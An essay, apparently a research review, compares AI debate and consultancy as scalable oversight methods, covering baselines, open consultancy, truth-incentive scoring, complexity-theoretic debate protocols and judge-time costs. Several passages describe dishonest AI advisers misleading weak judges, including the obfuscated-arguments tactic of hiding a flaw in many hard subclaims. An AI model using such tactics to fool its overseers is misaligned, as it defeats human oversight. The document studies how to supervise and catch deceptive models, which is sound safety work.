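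### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Much of debate's lead over a single consultant exists because the consultant often argues for the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the standard result amounts to finding that hearing both sides is better than "hearing only the wrong side 50% of the time". They think this is worth knowing but of little use for choosing the best way to supervise a model.

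A trusting judge makes the baseline weaker still. Suppose consultants are right half the time and the judge agrees with them 90% of the time. Even if it agrees with every consultant who is right, it must also agree with four out of five who are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. Arnesen and colleagues say that the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Before fine-tuning, their own judge agreed 72% of the time, which caps accuracy at 78%. They fine-tuned it partly to get a tougher baseline. A debate judge can't lose accuracy this way, because it can't agree with both debaters.

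The 50/50 rule gives the judge no clue about which answer is right, and it produces as many misleading advisers as honest ones, which an experimenter needs to measure how judges cope with each. The advice people get is also usually one-sided. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

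Making the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time suits a stress test of what happens when the adviser misleads. It gives a poor estimate of what people lose by asking one model, because the models they consult aren't wrong half the time.

### Letting the AI choose its side

Kenton and colleagues therefore tested an open version of each method. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would choose. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it would choose, and the other opposes it. They reused existing conversations, selecting those in which the consultant's or protagonist's assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The model's direct answer was right on 88% of questions with a source text, 84% of text-only questions without one, and 71% of questions with images.

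When the consultant's answer was assigned at random, debate had led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. That lead disappeared or reversed once the consultant could choose its side. Judges sided with the consultant at least as often as with the protagonist on every kind of task. On tasks with a source text, open consultancy also led to more accurate verdicts than open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either method, and the weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

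The results look different when split by whether the AI was right. Judges were about equally convinced by a consultant who was right and one who was wrong. In a debate, they were slightly less likely to accept a correct protagonist and much more likely to reject a wrong one.

Both results can hold, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. Suppose a judge in open consultancy is right 95% of the time when the AI is right and 20% of the time when the AI is wrong, and the figures for open debate are 88% and 45%.

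| The AI's own answer is right on | Judge's accuracy, open consultancy | Judge's accuracy, open debate |
|---|---|---|
| 88% of questions | 86.0% | 82.8% |
| 78% of questions | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 60% of questions | 65.0% | 70.8% |

With these numbers, consultancy wins whenever the AI is right more than about 78% of the time. The overall score then rewards a judge for deferring to a good model, although the judge is there to catch the model's remaining mistakes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give an extreme example called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right side on more than 90% of a sample of grade-school maths problems, so OpenTrust would be more accurate than most forms of supervision even though it provides no supervision.

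Kenton and colleagues' comparison has two weaknesses. The questions an AI gets wrong are harder than average, so judges would do worse on them even with a neutral adviser. And nobody had trained these consultants to persuade. Recchia and colleagues note that Roger's original 2024 proposal for open consultancy rewards the model during training for convincing the evaluator, and that Roger considers this necessary for a strong baseline. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, which suggests that such training would make mistakes harder to catch.

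### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to stop asking how accurate the judge is and to ask whether the AI does better by telling the truth. Their agent score difference compares two runs on the same question, one with an AI that argues for the right answer and one with an AI that argues for the wrong answer:

agent score difference = log(*t*) − log(*f*)

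Here *t* is the judge's confidence in the right answer after hearing an AI argue for it, and *f* is the judge's confidence in the wrong answer after hearing an AI argue for that. If *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. If the judge believes whatever it hears, the difference is zero because lying scores as well as honesty, so OpenTrust gets no credit. The experimenter also no longer has to decide how often the consultant should argue for the wrong answer.

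In practice the paper uses a different formula, to avoid taking the log of zero. As printed, it simplifies to 2 × (*t* − *f*). In a consultancy with a 50/50 assignment, the judge's average confidence in the right answer is (*t* + 1 − *f*)/2, which also rises and falls with *t* − *f*. The practical version of the new measure therefore ranks methods in the same order as the judge's average confidence under the rule the paper criticises, though the interpretation is different. The log version can rank methods differently because it depends on the ratio of *t* to *f*.

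The experiment used 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the advocates, some with a calculator. The last column converts the scores with the formula above.

| Arm | Agent score difference | Average confidence in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
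| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

The judge did far worse with consultancy than alone, and worse than when it read one argument without replying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation itself makes this judge easier to manipulate. If so, debate's large lead over consultancy on this task mostly reflects how badly consultancy did, and debate's lead of three to five points of confidence over the unaided judge is the more useful comparison.

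They describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. It had no arm with two independent arguments, so it can't show how much of that small lead came from hearing a second side and how much came from the exchange. Four-turn debates did about as well as two-turn debates, as one would expect if most of the benefit came from hearing both openings.

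## Whose budget should be equal, the debaters' or the judge's?

A developer who has three copies of a model debate a maths problem wants a better answer for the money. Every token an agent reads or writes adds to the bill, so the fair baseline is a single agent that may spend the same total. A laboratory that shows a person a debate between two stronger models wants a reliable verdict from someone who knows less than the models and has little time, so the judge's reading and thinking are the scarce resource. If two methods each take ten minutes of the judge's time, the one that leads to more accurate verdicts is the better way to supervise the models, even if its debaters use far more tokens.

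Debate can therefore be a poor way to solve problems and still be a good way to supervise the solver.

### How a weak judge can decide hard questions

The theory behind the supervision claim comes from computational complexity. A calculation runs in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, and such calculations are usually treated as feasible. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program and ask what it can decide with different kinds of help.

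The judge program can answer the questions in a class called P on its own. If one AI gives it a solution to check, it can also answer those in NP, where a correct solution is easy to verify, as in sudoku. If two AIs with unlimited computing power debate and both play perfectly, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE. That class contains every question a computer could answer with a feasible amount of memory, however long it took, and nearly all computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

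Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, so Bob picks a half to dispute and Alice splits it again. After 20 splits a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one test, while Alice needed the exact count to win the debate.

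Irving and colleagues call these results analogies only, since no trained model plays perfectly and people are not programs. Their one experiment illustrates a fixed limit on the judge's reading, using an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters committed to different digits and took turns revealing pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images.

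The judge saw six pixels in both arms, but the debaters simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. The comparison is fair if the claim is about the judge's budget, but very unequal if it is about total computation. The baseline is also weak, because a single honest adviser choosing all six pixels might have done just as well.

### What the honest debater has to spend

Even for supervision, the debaters' computation can't be unlimited. A dishonest debater may break a false claim into so many difficult pieces that its opponent knows there is a flaw somewhere but can't find it. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in debate experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. If lying takes little computation and exposing the lie takes a great deal, a dishonest debater will beat an honest one of equal strength.

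*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits both the debaters' budget and the judge's. The honest debater may do little more work than solving the problem takes, and the judge may ask for only a few human judgements. In the simplest version, one model writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a single step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the debate were about a legal contract, a person would read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

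The judge saves time because the debater writes so much. The method works only if the model can write an argument that a person with enough patience could check from start to finish.

Human judgements also vary. In one of the paper's examples, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because of a clear flaw. It must estimate what share of people would agree, say 75%. If its opponent objects, human raters vote, and the first model wins if the result is close enough to its estimate. The number of ratings does not depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small shifts in individual judgements. The published protocol requires 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. Even with *K* = 1, that is about 20 million. Proofs of this kind rarely try to keep such constants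 small, but a laboratory would have to reduce the number greatly before using the method.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement to write everything out. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob assigns each part a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick a part whose probability she thinks is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob wins, so hiding a flaw no longer helps Alice. Under this protocol, an honest debater needs about as much computation as its opponent. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the method rejects some correct arguments because they depend too delicately on their parts. A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem, which had defined that delicacy wrongly.

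### How little can the judge read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the question and transcript the judge must inspect. They represent the calculation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's address and three more bits: its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a trillion gates, Alice writes a trillion bits and the judge reads about 43.

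The paper's main figure is about 20 bits for a question a million bits long. That is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on the whole input, and larger calculations need somewhat more, as the 43 bits show. The proof also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and nobody has shown that language models can debate in a way that lets a judge read so little. A person who reads one disputed step may need to read a good deal of the surrounding text to understand it.

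Most real arguments are not circuits, and the number of checks they need depends on how delicate they are. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that holds if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17, and checking one of her 66 at random has about a one in four chance of exposing her. If she says only 50 papers support it, she may be wrong about just one, and a random check then has only a 1 in 50 chance of exposing her.

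The debaters can split each paper's claim in the same way. With three levels of 99 there are 970,299 final claims, too many to check. Each run of the debate follows one path and ends with the judge checking one claim. If Alice's arguments all have the two-thirds majority, a run has at least a 1 in 64 (1/4³) chance of catching a lie, and 293 runs catch it 99% of the time. At a minute per check, that is almost five hours of a person's time for one question. If all her arguments are as delicate as the 50-paper one, the chance per run can fall to 1 in 125,000. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive.

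Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking one question at a time. Their limit applies to the total number of checks made by Bob and the judge. If Bob could predict human verdicts well, he might do most of the checking himself and take only suspicious claims to the judge, replacing hours of human work with tokens.

### Pricing the judge's minutes

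Khan and colleagues limited debates to 900 words in their experiments. A judge who reads 240 words a minute takes 3.75 minutes to read a debate of that length, which costs $2.50 at a wage of $40 an hour.

Suppose, for illustration, that tokens cost $5 per million to read and $25 per million to write. If the debaters write one draft of each argument, they write 1,200 tokens and read a 6,900-token story six times, for a total of about 24 cents. A consultant who fills the same 900 words with three longer arguments reads the story three times, for a total of about 14 cents.

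The table adds two set-ups that cost more. In the first, the models choose every argument by best-of-16 sampling. In the second, they also write 2,000 tokens of private reasoning before each draft. Both cost estimates assume that the provider charges for the story once per set of drafts.

| Set-up | Debaters' tokens | Consultant's tokens | Judge's time, either arm | Extra total cost of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
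| One draft per argument | $0.24 | $0.14 | $2.50 | 4% |
| Best of 16 drafts | $1.07 | $0.83 | $2.50 | 7% |
| Best of 16, with private reasoning | $5.87 | $3.23 | $2.50 | 46% |

With the first two set-ups, matching the debaters' tokens hardly matters, because the judge's time is most of the cost in both arms. With private reasoning, the debate costs about $2.65 more than the consultancy. That would pay for four more minutes of the consultancy judge's time, enough to read the whole transcript again. A slightly more accurate debate might lose its lead if the consultancy's judge had twice as long. If the judge is a specialist paid $200 an hour, the extra cost falls from 46% to 17%.

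The judge probably spends longer than reading speed suggests. Khan and colleagues report over a thousand hours of annotators' time and 6,476 judgements. If those hours cover all the judgements, each took at least nine minutes on average, or about $6 at the same wage. Reading the story instead would take the judge nearly 22 minutes at 240 words a minute and cost about $14, so a debate with simple drafts saves money even if each verdict takes nine minutes.

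The costs are very different when the judge is an AI, as it is in most experiments. A model can read the 900-word debate for less than a cent and the whole story for 3.5 cents, but the debate costs more overall than the text it replaces. Debate therefore doesn't save money on this task, though a supervisor who lacks the expert's knowledge may have no such text to read.

Something similar happens if people judge only a few of the debates. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts, because human time is expensive. If a person judged one debate in a hundred, the average human cost per debate would fall from $2.50 to 2.5 cents. The cheapest debate in the table would then cost about two thirds more than the consultancy, before counting the predictor's tokens. A study that justifies a large token bill on the grounds that the judge's time is scarce therefore has to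 state how often a person will judge.

### The same tokens for a single adviser

A sceptic could accept that the judge's time is scarce but still object to ignoring the debaters' tokens. A laboratory that has two debaters write 96 drafts could give the same computation to one adviser, which could think for longer or look for better evidence without giving the judge more to read. If the debate beats an adviser that had less computation, the extra computation might explain the gap.

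Khan and colleagues' results suggest that equal computation would not have closed the gap. They built 20 debaters from four models, varying the number of drafts and rounds of criticism to make some more persuasive than others. The more persuasive the debater, the bigger its advantage when it defended the right answer. In debates between copies of the same debater on a separate set of questions, GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when the debaters were more persuasive.

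The effect was the opposite with consultants. Choosing the best of more drafts helped consultants who defended wrong answers more than those who defended right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had made the models good at defending correct answers, so selection improved arguments for wrong answers more. Spending the same on debaters and consultants therefore may not help both equally, and here it would probably have widened debate's lead.

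This is a good reply to the claim that token counts alone explain the result, but studies should still report them. These consultants had to defend an assigned answer. An adviser that chooses its own, as in open consultancy, could use extra computation to get the answer right before it tries to persuade anyone. A supervision study should include such an adviser with as many tokens as the debaters, and should also report a version with fewer tokens, because a baseline that gets worse with more computation is strongest when it uses little.

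The cost of tokens also affects whether anyone will use debate. Irving and colleagues worry that a model may need more capacity to win debates than to answer directly, which would leave developers with a weaker system for the same money. A trained model can answer without debating once it is in use, so the extra token cost would fall mostly on training.

Giving the judge more time doesn't always help either. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. It may be better to spend extra time on doubtful cases. Verdicts with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. A laboratory could send the other questions to a second judge.

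Zhang and colleagues study a single adviser whose human user has a fixed amount of effort to spend. In their example, an organiser checks whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 200 requirements and breaks one of them. Checking one requirement at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. The organiser could check every requirement, but if a person wrongly fails 1% of sound items, a perfect schedule would pass all 200 checks only 13% of the time. An opposing AI that had found the conflict could point to it, and the organiser would need only one check.

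An opponent's report of no conflict is informative to the organiser only if the opponent searched hard enough to find one if it existed. The number of tokens it used in searching is therefore part of the evidence for the verdict, even though the judge never reads those tokens.
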